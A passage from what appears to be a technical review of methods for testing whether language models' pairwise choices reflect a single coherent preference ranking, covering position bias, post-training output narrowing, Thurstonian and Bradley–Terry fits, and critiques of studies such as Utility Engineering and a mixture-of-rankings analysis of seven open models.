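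The additional failures on the random utility test come from the answers that did vary, so we can't conclude from the rarity of mixed menus that these failures are structural.

The developers are more cautious in a smaller experiment, PrefGraph's *LLM Prompt Consistency*, where GPT-4o-mini chose software packages from 60 menus under each of five system prompts. They warn that a model with a stable 80 to 20 preference can fail the single-ranking test just because it sometimes gives the minority answer, so they count a violation as genuine only if it also appears at temperature 0. Under a prompt that stressed caution, a violation appeared at both 0 and 0.7. With no system prompt, one appeared only at 0.7, and the developers classed it as noise. Testing at temperature 0 removes sampling error, but a near tie can still produce a violation there.

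### Option position

The order in which options are listed can also produce contradictions. The model in the earlier example, which always picks the first option, looks perfectly consistent if the experimenter lists each pair alphabetically. If the pairs are instead presented as A or B, B or C, and C or A, the same model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is a cycle, even though the model again gives the same answer every time a pair is repeated.

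If the experimenter presents the options in every order equally often and pools the answers, this model chooses each option half the time from pairs and a third of the time from triples. It then passes the random utility test, because an equal mixture of all rankings produces the same shares.

Most models respond to both position and content. In a simple representation, d is the logit gap in favour of x when position has no effect, and a is the amount that position adds to whichever option comes first. The gap is then d + a when x comes first and d − a when it comes second. The table shows the probability of choosing x when a = 5.

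| Gap from content (d) | x listed first | x listed second | Both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

In the first row, the model would seldom give mixed answers when the order is fixed, but switching the order changes its answer. Pooling the two orders gives 51%, which looks like indifference. In the last row, the same position effect makes almost no difference because the content gap is much larger.

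Real models show a similar pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position affects choices mainly when the two options are close in value. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), how often answers change with option order tracks accuracy and output uncertainty across 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks. It also cites work by Tamba, who tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect a position effect only where accuracy was roughly 60 to 95%.

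Some small models choose almost entirely by position. PriceBench's *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* gave models thousands of choices between New York hotels at temperature 0, presenting each choice in two orders. Llama 3.2 1B took the first hotel every time, Mistral 7B 99.5% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B 98.5%. Two 8-billion-parameter Llama models took it 88.2% of the time. PriceBench excluded all five from its analysis of preferences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 took the first hotel about half the time.

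A model scores half if it ignores position, but it can also score half if it favours the first option on some questions and the second on others. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compares a system called JEV with language models on political science tasks. In one of its studies, the average position effect was only 0.3 percentage points, but swapping the order changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs. Replaying 493 identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4%. These figures appear to describe JEV, so they are weak evidence about language models, but they show that a repeat test can miss many of the changes that swapping the order reveals.

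A position effect can also look like indecision. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could pay out in time, but the model picked the larger sum 47 to 53% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the position of the options rather than uncertainty. With no deadline, the same model's preference was stable when they swapped the options, so the strength of a position effect on one question is a poor guide to its strength on another.

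A model's position bias may not stay constant even on the same question. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which models compared human-written and model-written texts. The order of the texts decided a median of 40% of the items. In two runs of the same GPT-3.5 comparison on the same day, the model chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. Averaging over orders would not correct for such a change between runs.

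The hiring reversal might be a position effect. PrefGraph lists the pair as hold, phone screen and the triple as reject, hold, phone screen. If the prompts used the same order, a model that always picked the second option would choose phone screen from the pair and hold from the triple, which are the observed answers. GPT-4o-mini can't have followed that rule throughout, because it would have failed the single-ranking test in every job-screening configuration. But a weaker tendency to pick the second option could have decided a close case. In that order, hold is in the middle of the triple by both position and severity, so a preference for the middle position and a preference for the moderate option would produce the same choice.

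### Why the answers are so peaked

Some menus have an obvious answer, and a temperature below 1 sharpens any distribution. After training a model to predict text, developers make it more useful, usually by showing it good answers and rewarding it for producing preferred ones. Several recent studies find that this second stage, called post-training, also narrows the range of a model's outputs.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measures this by the entropy of the first token, which is how spread out the token's probability distribution is. When a prompt asks only for "1" or "2", the first token is the whole answer. For two answers, entropy is 1 bit at 50 to 50, about 0.47 at 90 to 10 and about 0.08 at 99 to 1. First-token entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers, and training on high-reward examples lowered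 it much more than training on low-reward ones.

The training data also matter. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the open Olmo 3 models through three separate series of post-training stages. The same method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the data. The loss was in the model's weights, so changing the format in which the model writes out its reasoning would not restore diversity.

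Researchers have not settled on one cause of this narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the goal of maximising average reward. If one answer earns slightly more reward than another, a model maximises its average by always giving that answer. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including side effects of the limits that a common training algorithm places on each update, and adds its own, a build-up of variance over long training runs.

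Developers often counter the narrowing with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result for two answers is

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If the original model prefers an answer by 60 to 40, a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.02 multiply the odds by about 148, raising that answer's probability from 60% to 99.6%.

This calculation treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't force the answers to different menus to be consistent. Suppose that before post-training a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, which a mixture of rankings can explain. If the reward favours the more probable answer on every pair, all three figures rise to 99.6%, and no mixture can explain them. A reward based on one consistent ranking would instead remove the cycle. Post-training can therefore strengthen a contradiction or correct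 it, and the sharpness of the final answers doesn't show which happened.

The link to GPT-4o-mini's answers is only an inference. OpenAI has not released the model as it was before post-training, so outside researchers can't compare its answers before and after. Much of the research also measures variety in longer texts, and that variety can decrease without making the answer to a two-option question more certain.

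### Checks that expose contradictions

Menus need to overlap in ways that allow a contradiction. Asking the model to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and D can never reveal a cycle, because every possible set of answers fits some ranking. Adding a choice between A and C makes a cycle among A, B and C possible. Offering all three together tests whether a third option changes the model's choice between any two of them.

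The experimenter should also present each menu in every order and test each order separately before pooling. Labels should be varied in the same way, because *GYROval* (2026) cites a study of 43 models that found a bias toward the label "A" even when the option order was randomised. With two options, separating the effects of content, position and label takes four versions of the question, since either option can come first and either can be labelled "A".

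Rewording the prompt tests whether the answers depend on phrasing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that checking outputs one at a time can't reveal that they have become too narrow, since each may look good, but that properties such as robustness to paraphrase can. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a coefficient fitted to the choices of Qwen 3 14B was 0.63 with the baseline wording and 0.51 with a compact table. Both standard errors were below 0.01, so repetition had made the estimates precise, but they still differed.

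However, a rewording must keep the meaning the same. In the software-package experiment, GPT-4o-mini most often chose a package called httpx under four of the prompts and an older one, requests, under the cautious prompt. PrefGraph's cautious prompt included an instruction to prioritise stability and backward compatibility, which is a reason to choose differently, so the change of favourite is not a contradiction.

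These checks can use no more answers than repetition does. The benchmark used 300 answers per configuration at temperature 0.7. Its ten pairs have two possible orders each and its five triples have six, which makes 50 versions. Two wordings of each version, with three answers to each wording, would also take 300 answers. Even a few of these questions would help in the hiring case. If the model still chose the hold when the hold came first on the list and rejection came last, a middle position on the list could not explain the choice.

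## Fitting one ranking plus noise to repeated comparisons

A model whose answers vary or contradict each other may still have a single underlying ranking that random noise sometimes hides. Researchers who take this view estimate the ranking from many noisy answers and check how well it predicts new ones. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Utility Engineering*. They argue that language models have coherent values and that more capable models have more coherent ones. They expect some violations of transitivity in any real set of preferences, attribute them to noise, and measure coherence by how well a noise model fits the answers.

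### How the answers were collected

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, presented as observations about the state of the world, and asked which implied state each model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B".

A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report using 8,965 of them, or about 7%. They asked each model about each of these pairs twenty times at temperature 1, ten times in each order, which makes nearly 180,000 answers per model.

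An algorithm chose the pairs, starting with random ones. It estimated a score for every outcome, then repeatedly added pairs with similar scores whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. Pairs with similar scores are the most informative. Comparing a kayak with an asteroid adds little, because almost any set of scores would predict that the kayak wins. The researchers tested the final scores on randomly chosen pairs that they had kept out of the fitting.

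### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model named after Thurstone, whose 1927 account of fluctuating judgments is described above. Each outcome o has a utility U(o) that varies from choice to choice, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The chooser draws a utility for each of the two outcomes independently and picks the higher one, so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

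Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If x's mean is one unit above y's and both standard deviations are 1, the chooser picks x 76% of the time. If y's standard deviation is 3 instead, the figure drops to 62%.

Each outcome has its own mean and variance, so the researchers estimated 1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes. Other teams use a simpler form. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every standard deviation at 1, which leaves only the means to estimate.

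One ranking plus noise implies strong stochastic transitivity if the noise is the same for every option, but not if the variances differ. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The chooser then picks x over y 92% of the time and y over z 63% of the time, but x over z only 74% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last rate to be at least 92%, the larger of the first two. Weak stochastic transitivity holds whatever the variances are, because an option wins more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher. A fitted Thurstonian model therefore never contains a majority cycle, and any cycle in the data counts as a misfit or as sampling error.

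### Decisiveness, cycles and scale

Mazeika and colleagues measure decisiveness by the share of answers that go to the more popular option, averaged over pairs. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 58.7% for a simulated model that answered at random. The random figure is above 50% because twenty random answers per pair rarely split evenly. The fitted scores predicted GPT-4o's majority choice on 92.0% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for the random answers.

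The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and report that fewer than 1% formed cycles in the largest models. For GPT-4o, they give a log probability of −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10, as in the first version's plot.

All three measures improved with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam the researchers use as their measure of scale. In the first version, MMLU scores correlated with decisiveness at 0.80 and with the logarithm of the cycle rate at −0.79. In the NeurIPS version, they correlated with accuracy on held-out pairs at 0.76. But these results partly overlap. If a model chooses each option close to 50% of the time on many pairs, chance decides which option gets the majority, and those majorities form cycles and are hard to predict. A model that becomes more decisive will therefore usually improve on the other two measures.

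Mazeika and colleagues also have evidence from outside the comparisons. They trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but came close to the accuracy of the fitted scores on one with 70 billion. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

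### The Bradley–Terry model

The main alternative to the Thurstonian model gives each option i a positive strength πᵢ:

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Ok and Tserenjigmid's example with scores of 20, 19 and 18 follows the same rule. The model gives each option one number and no separate variance, so it always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

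Suppose a language model answers twenty times about each pair of three options. It picks A over B 15 times, B over C 12 times and A over C 14 times, so A has 29 wins, B has 17 and C has 14. A standard method of fitting starts with every strength at 1 and repeatedly applies this update:

new πᵢ = wins of i / Σⱼ ( nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) )

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. In the first round, the sum is 20/2 + 20/2 = 20 for every option, which gives strengths of 1.45, 0.85 and 0.70. Further rounds change them less and less. Scaled so that C has a strength of 1, they settle at 2.94 for A and 1.24 for B.

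| Pair | Observed share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 55% |
| A over C | 70% | 75% |

The fit reproduces each option's total wins but not the win shares within individual pairs. The observed shares violate strong stochastic transitivity because A beats C less often than it beats B, whereas the fitted probabilities satisfy it. With twenty answers per pair, differences of 5 percentage points are well within sampling error, so these data give no reason to reject the model.

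A strong cycle has a larger effect. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 18 of 20 answers, every option wins 20 of its 40 comparisons. The fitted model then gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. From the scores alone, the language model would seem indifferent between the options.

### Five rankings of 200 films

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used Bradley–Terry scores to test whether models favour films that critics admire or films that sell tickets. They tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral on 200 films. Each model answered 4,000 questions in each of five separate runs at temperature 0, with the two films in each question in random order. Acclaimed films with little commercial success beat commercial hits without critical acclaim in 66 to 88% of their comparisons, depending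 on the model.

To check whether single answers were stable, the researchers gave each model the same comparison ten times. Depending on the model, an average of 95.9 to 100% of the answers matched the majority answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models never changed an answer in 400 calls.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely whole rankings agree. It is 1 for two identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The mean correlation between runs ranged from 0.831 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.925 for GPT-5.4 Nano. For n items ranked without ties and a correlation of ρ, the average squared change in rank is (1 − ρ)(n² − 1)/6. With 200 films, taking the square root gives a typical change of about 22 places between runs at a correlation of 0.925, 34 places at 0.831, and 82 places for unrelated rankings.

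Jee and Shaw thus found the least stable rankings in a model that had always given the same answer when a question was repeated. Its rankings could still vary because each run chose its own pairs as it went along and randomised the order of the films, and repeating one question tests neither source of variation.

The researchers also varied the wording of the question for the four larger models. Asking which film the model preferred, which it liked more and which was closer to its taste produced rankings with mean correlations of 0.843 to 0.884. Reruns with the same wording differed by about as much, so these changes in phrasing seem to have had little effect. A fourth wording asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, and its rankings correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. But this is a different question, which a person might also answer differently.

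Jee and Shaw counted cycles among all sets of three films in which every pair had been compared. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of these sets were cycles, compared with the 25% expected from fair coin tosses. They also simulated answers from the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, which produced cycles in 16.1% to 19.9% of sets.

They conclude that Bradley–Terry is a cautious approximation, since the models are more coherent than it assumes. But the result is also evidence that Bradley–Terry misdescribes why the answers vary. It treats a close comparison as nearly a coin toss every time, whereas these models almost always repeated their answer. Most of the remaining cycles therefore probably come from fixed reactions to particular pairs or from the order of the films, so asking the same questions again would not remove them.

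### Why rankings can be steadier than answers

A score combines many answers, so much of the noise in individual answers cancels out. In each of Jee and Shaw's runs, a film appeared in 40 comparisons on average. Suppose the films' true win rates against random opponents have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 40 answers per film, sampling error adds a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the correlation between the win rates in two runs is

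20² / (20² + 7.25²) ≈ 0.88

That is in the middle of the range for the film rankings. But if the scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, this spread of win rates implies that a model asked a randomly chosen question twice would give different answers about a third of the time. A researcher could therefore report a highly stable ranking of 200 films even though a user who asked twice about the same two films could get different answers.

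The correlation also depends on how different the options are. Adding a few terrible films to the list would raise the correlation, because every run would rank them last, but the model's ranking of the good films would be no more stable.

### Why a good fit does not establish a single ranking

Mazeika and colleagues point out that random choices over a large set of outcomes would almost never fit a utility model well. Their test on held-out pairs confirms that GPT-4o's choices are far from random, but choices can be non-random in many ways without following a single ranking.

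Suppose a model sorts 500 outcomes into five levels of 100, from terrible to excellent, and always prefers the higher level. Within a level, its choices are arbitrary but fixed, as if set by one coin toss per pair. About 80% of random pairs come from different levels. Scores would predict all of those and half of the rest, so their accuracy would be about 90%. A cycle is possible only when all three outcomes come from the same level, so about 1% of triples would be cycles. The model would be perfectly decisive and its figures would look much like GPT-4o's, but its choices within each level would contain thousands of cycles.

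The probes do not settle the matter either, because a probe could also predict most choices from the activations of a model that represented only the five levels.

The fit also looks better when the options are easy to compare. In Jee and Shaw's film study, Bradley–Terry scores predicted 68.9 to 83.0% of held-out comparisons, well below the 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. But Jee and Shaw deliberately concentrated on close matches, while Mazeika and colleagues tested random pairs from a list with items as different as kayaks and disasters.

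Accuracy also ignores the size of the probabilities. If the fitted model predicts 55% for an option that wins 95% of the time, the prediction counts as correct. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) also uses accuracy as its measure of coherence. Testing the noise model requires checking whether the gaps between predicted and observed probabilities are larger than sampling error allows. Researchers have done this for seven open models.

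### Replications and criticisms

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the method with outcomes about saving members of a religion, an animal species or a country. Saving more lives should have a higher utility, and the average rank correlation between lives saved and utility was 0.9998. The paper still describes a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, got much worse results when they varied the quality of an outcome. They took 100 outcomes from Utility Engineering and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, using one language model to help write them and another to check them. They compared every version with the same 30 statements, asking about each pair twenty times at temperature 0. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer an improved version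 of that outcome, so the outcome's win rate should never fall as it gets better. The table shows how often all seven versions met this condition.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than the middle-sized one. This is evidence against steady improvement with scale, though from only one family of models. Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy for the fit to establish that a model has coherent values.

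The two results are compatible, because Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that could vary only in quantity. A model can reliably prefer saving ten people to saving five and still handle improvements in quality inconsistently. Their main score counts one small dip in seven win rates as a failure, so they add measures of the overall trend. A model that always answered "A" would pass the main score every time, because all its win rates would be 50%.

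Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, question whether one set of scores can describe a model across different tasks. They had five models choose between outcomes with no special context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but rankings within a subject varied substantially. Mazeika and colleagues had found very similar scores across languages, typing errors and unrelated software logs, but none of those changes gave the model a different task while choosing.

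Changing the context had a particularly large effect on exchange rates, the most widely discussed results in Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering*. Trhlik and colleagues found that it changed the rates by a median factor of 2.47. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A summary published with Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which uses a similar method, describes the original finding as about twenty American lives for one Nigerian life.

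These exchange rates are sensitive to small changes in the scores because of how Mazeika and colleagues calculate them. They fit the utility of N lives in country X with the curve a ln N + b. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), where b₁ and b₂ are the heights of their curves. With a slope of 0.2, raising one curve by 0.18 multiplies the rate by about 2.5. The ranking of most outcomes could stay the same after such a change.

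Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are also hard to interpret because the prompt doesn't describe the rest of the world, so each model may assume something different. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured could give a low score to news of a cure without caring less about cancer.

Mazeika and colleagues also answer an objection about position bias. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders, but when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option whichever came first. They argue that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and they show that averaging the two orders improves predictions on held-out pairs. However, an ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern, since it would also decide only the close cases. Adding "no preference" as a third answer would help separate the two explanations.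 If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should answer "no preference" for that pair and still choose either the money or the car at the other two sums.

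## Seven open models: one noisy ranking or several rankings

If a model's answers come from one ranking plus noise, how often it picks each option should differ from the fitted probabilities only by sampling error. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They conclude that no single noisy ranking explains the answers and that a mixture of several rankings often predicts them better. Their evidence against a single ranking with the same noise on every option is strong, but their evidence that a model switches between rankings is much weaker.

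### Fifty items in each of four tasks

Two of the tasks have correct answers. In one, the models choose which of two US cities has more people, and in the other, which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. In the remaining two tasks, they choose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, a large study of human judgments about such dilemmas, and differ in features such as age, profession and whether they are crossing legally.

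The models compared all 1,225 possible pairs of fifty items. Each pair appeared in eight versions: four wordings, each in both orders. For the jokes, two of the wordings told the model that it was a comedian. Each item had a random letter as its label, and the researchers discarded any answer that named neither letter.

Each model answered each version repeatedly at the default temperature in its configuration file. Chawla and colleagues don't report the temperatures or the number of repeats. Default temperatures can differ between models, so one model's answers may vary more than another's only because of this setting.

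### Strong stochastic transitivity and the deficit

The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x beats z at least as often as x beats y and as y beats z. A single ranking with equal noise on every option meets this requirement, because win rates then depend only on the gaps between scores, and the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two.

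Chawla and colleagues measure violations with a deficit:

D = average over triples of max( max(P(x over y), P(y over z)) − P(x over z), 0 )

They order all the items by Borda count, an item's average win rate against the other 49, to decide which option in a triple is x, y or z. Suppose x beats y 80% of the time, y beats z 70% of the time and x beats z 60% of the time. The deficit is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If x instead beat z 85% of the time, the deficit would be zero. Fifty items give 19,600 triples to average over.

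Sampling error alone produces a positive average. If three jokes are equally funny to a model, the observed win rates might be 55%, 60% and 50%, which gives a deficit of 0.1. Errors in the other direction don't cancel this out, because no triple can have a negative deficit. The researchers therefore use a bootstrap, a simulation based on the observed data, to estimate how large the average should be if one ranking plus noise were correct:

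1. They fit a curve that converts the gap between two items' Borda counts into a win probability. It can have any shape as long as it never falls and gives 50% when the gap is zero.
2. They use the fitted probabilities to simulate as many answers for each pair as the model actually gave.
3. They calculate the deficit for the simulated answers, repeat the simulation 1,000 times, and count how often the simulated deficit is at least as large as the real one.

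With a flexible curve, a poor fit can't be blamed on a particular formula, as it could be with a Bradley–Terry model. But the curve is also an approximation, because it relies on gaps between Borda counts. If a model has one ranking plus noise, its win probabilities depend on gaps between the underlying scores, and the Borda gaps track those closely only when the scores are fairly close together.

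### The rejections

A single ranking plus noise failed to fit the pooled answers in nearly all combinations of model and task. Pooling could cause this if a model ranked the items differently under different wordings or orders, so the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight versions. They report results for 27 of the 28 combinations, omitting Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives. In all 27, a single ranking plus noise failed to fit any of the versions. The main text gives all the p-values as below 0.01, but the note to the results table gives them only as 0.05 or below, with most at 0.001.

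The excess deficit (the real deficit minus the simulated average) is more informative than the p-values. For a typical version, it ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. An excess of 0.02 points is too small to matter in practice and could come from the approximation in the fitted curve. An average excess of several points per triple, over thousands of triples, is much harder to explain that way.

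These checks may not remove the effect of the labels. The researchers' pseudocode draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for all eight versions, and they did not repeat the test with fixed labels. If a model found three jokes equally funny and always picked the label that comes earlier in the alphabet, the letters would decide each pair the same way in all eight versions. A quarter of such triples would form cycles, and neither repeating the question nor fixing the wording and order would reveal the cause. Drawing new letters for each answer would average out this bias.

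A model can also fail the test without its majority choices forming a cycle. The method adapts *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024), which splits a set of comparisons into a part that follows scores and a circular part. Suppose, on scores alone, team A would beat team B by one goal, B would beat C by one, and A would beat C by two. A circular part of size b adds b goals to A's margin over B and to B's margin over C, and subtracts b goals from A's margin over C. Strong transitivity fails when b exceeds half a goal, but a cycle appears only when b exceeds two goals. Chawla and colleagues call the models' preferences intransitive, but they don't report results for weak stochastic transitivity, so many of the violations may be compatible with a clear majority ranking.

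### Two meanings of "random utility"

Chawla and colleagues write that their test rules out every random utility model. They use the term narrowly, to mean one ranking plus noise with the same distribution for every option. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) likewise describes such a model as an innate quality plus noise.

In the broad sense, any probability distribution over rankings counts as a random utility model. This sense rests on a classic result by Block and Marschak that Colonius cites in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020). *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also includes populations of rankings among its examples. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is a random utility model in this sense, so their test can't have ruled out the whole class.

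Even a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity if the noise varies by option, as we saw with the Thurstonian model. In a more extreme case, x, y and z have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The chooser almost always picks x over y, but is so unsure about z that x and y each beat it only a little more than half the time. The table compares this case with three others.

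| Source of the choices | x over y | y over z | x over z | Deficit | Triangle inequality (left-hand side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same means, every standard deviation 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Same means, standard deviations 0.1, 0.1 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Ranking xyz 60% of the time, yzx 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| No mixture of rankings | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

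A single ranking with unequal noise and a mixture of two rankings produce almost the same deficit. The deficit is smaller in the last row, which neither can explain. A large deficit is therefore a reason to reject equal noise, but it doesn't show which assumption should replace it.

Chawla and colleagues name Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model as an example of the view they reject. Their rejection applies to the Bradley–Terry model and to Thurstonian models with equal variances, but not directly to Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives every outcome its own variance.

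Moderate stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition, would be a better test of the unequal-variance model. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines it as requiring x to beat z at least as often as the smaller of two figures, how often x beats y and how often y beats z. He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, show that it holds for a broad family of models, including those with normal noise that varies by option or is correlated between options. The second row of the table passes, because x beats z 58% of the time and the smaller figure is 54%. The last row fails, because 70% is below 90%. The column headed "MST" in Chawla and colleagues' results is a different measure, of cyclic patterns.

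The researchers fit mixtures of rankings but did not report using the triangle inequality to check whether any mixture could explain the choices. In one of their examples, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, with a strong preference in the last case. A mixture can explain this only if the probabilities of these three choices add up to 2 or less. When Wasson and colleagues tested other models on moral vignettes, most sets of choices fitted no mixture.

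### Building a mixture of Bradley–Terry models

The proposed alternative is a mixture of up to five components, each with its own score for every item. It describes an answer as the result of three steps:

1. Draw component k with probability πₖ. A new draw takes place for every answer.
2. With probability αₖ, choose between the two items by tossing a fair coin.
3. Otherwise, choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, using component k's scores.

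The coin toss is there because language models often refuse to choose in difficult cases or say that they are picking at random. If θᵢₖ is the logarithm of item i's strength in component k, then component k picks i over j with probability

Pₖ(i over j) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))

and the overall choice probability is the average of these values, weighted by the πₖ.

Suppose component 1 has a weight of 60%, a coin-toss rate of 10%, and a score for A that is 2 higher than its score for B. It picks A 84% of the time. Component 2 has a weight of 40%, a coin-toss rate of 20%, and a score for A that is 1 lower than its score for B, so it picks A 32% of the time. Overall, the model picks A with probability 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.32, or about 63%. A single Bradley–Terry model could also give 63% for this pair, and the two descriptions differ only when fitted to many pairs at once.

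With five components, the model has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of 50 items. The researchers use a prior distribution that favours putting most of the weight on a few components, which discourages unnecessary ones. They estimate the weights, scores and coin-toss rates together by drawing thousands of plausible sets of values.

The data don't record which component produced each answer. Each answer involves a new draw of a component, so only the number of wins for each pair affects the fit, and different mixtures can produce the same numbers. If every pair splits evenly, the model could be following xyz half the time and zyx the other half, splitting its answers the same way between xzy and yzx, or choosing at random. The win counts don't distinguish these cases, so the fitted components depend on the assumptions in the Bradley–Terry formula and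 the prior as well as on the answers.

### How many components the models needed

Chawla and colleagues summarise each fit by an effective component count, which is the exponential of the entropy of the weights. For example, two components count as 2 if their weights are equal, and as about 1.4 if the weights are 90% and 10%. Each cell below gives the median excess deficit across the eight versions, in percentage points, followed by the effective component count. An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly, meaning the estimation procedure did not settle reliably on an answer.

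| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 / 1.6* | 7.8 / 4.9 | 1.7 / 3.0 | 2.1 / 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 1.9 | 2.4 / 1.0 | 4.1 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 / 3.1 | 3.3 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 3.1 / 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 / 2.0 | 2.6 / 3.9 | 1.7 / 2.2 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 / 3.5* | 9.2 / 2.4 | 6.3 / 4.9 | 7.7 / 1.0 |
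| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 / 1.9 | 3.9 / 2.8* | 3.0 / 3.0 | 5.5 / 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.9 | 0.02 / 1.1 | not given / 3.0* |

In 19 of the 28 fits, the effective count was above 1.5. In the other nine, it was close to 1, although all nine combinations had failed the test of one ranking plus noise. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the excess deficit of 7.7 points is among the highest in the table but the mixture model found only one component. This kind of mixture has not captured the cause of the violations there. Across the 27 combinations with both figures, the correlation between excess deficit and component count is only about 0.3.

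The convergence problems affect four fits. Two of these produced the lowest and highest joke counts above 1, so the reported range of 1.64 to 3.49 is especially uncertain. The counts of 4.9 also need caution. The maximum allowed was five, so the weights must have been spread almost evenly over all the available components, and a higher limit might have produced higher counts.

Chawla and colleagues checked the procedure on simulated data. It recovered the scores almost perfectly when there was one component, and fairly well when there were five. It did worse when many components had similar scores or when most answers were coin tosses. But the simulated answers all came from the mixture model. Simulating a single ranking with unequal noise would show whether the procedure wrongly reports several components. The published intervals can't be used to check this, because they were calculated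 assuming that the mixture model is correct. That applies even to narrow intervals, such as the 95% interval of 2.98 to 3.00 for DeepSeek-R1 14B's count on city populations.

### Predicting pairs the model has not been fitted to

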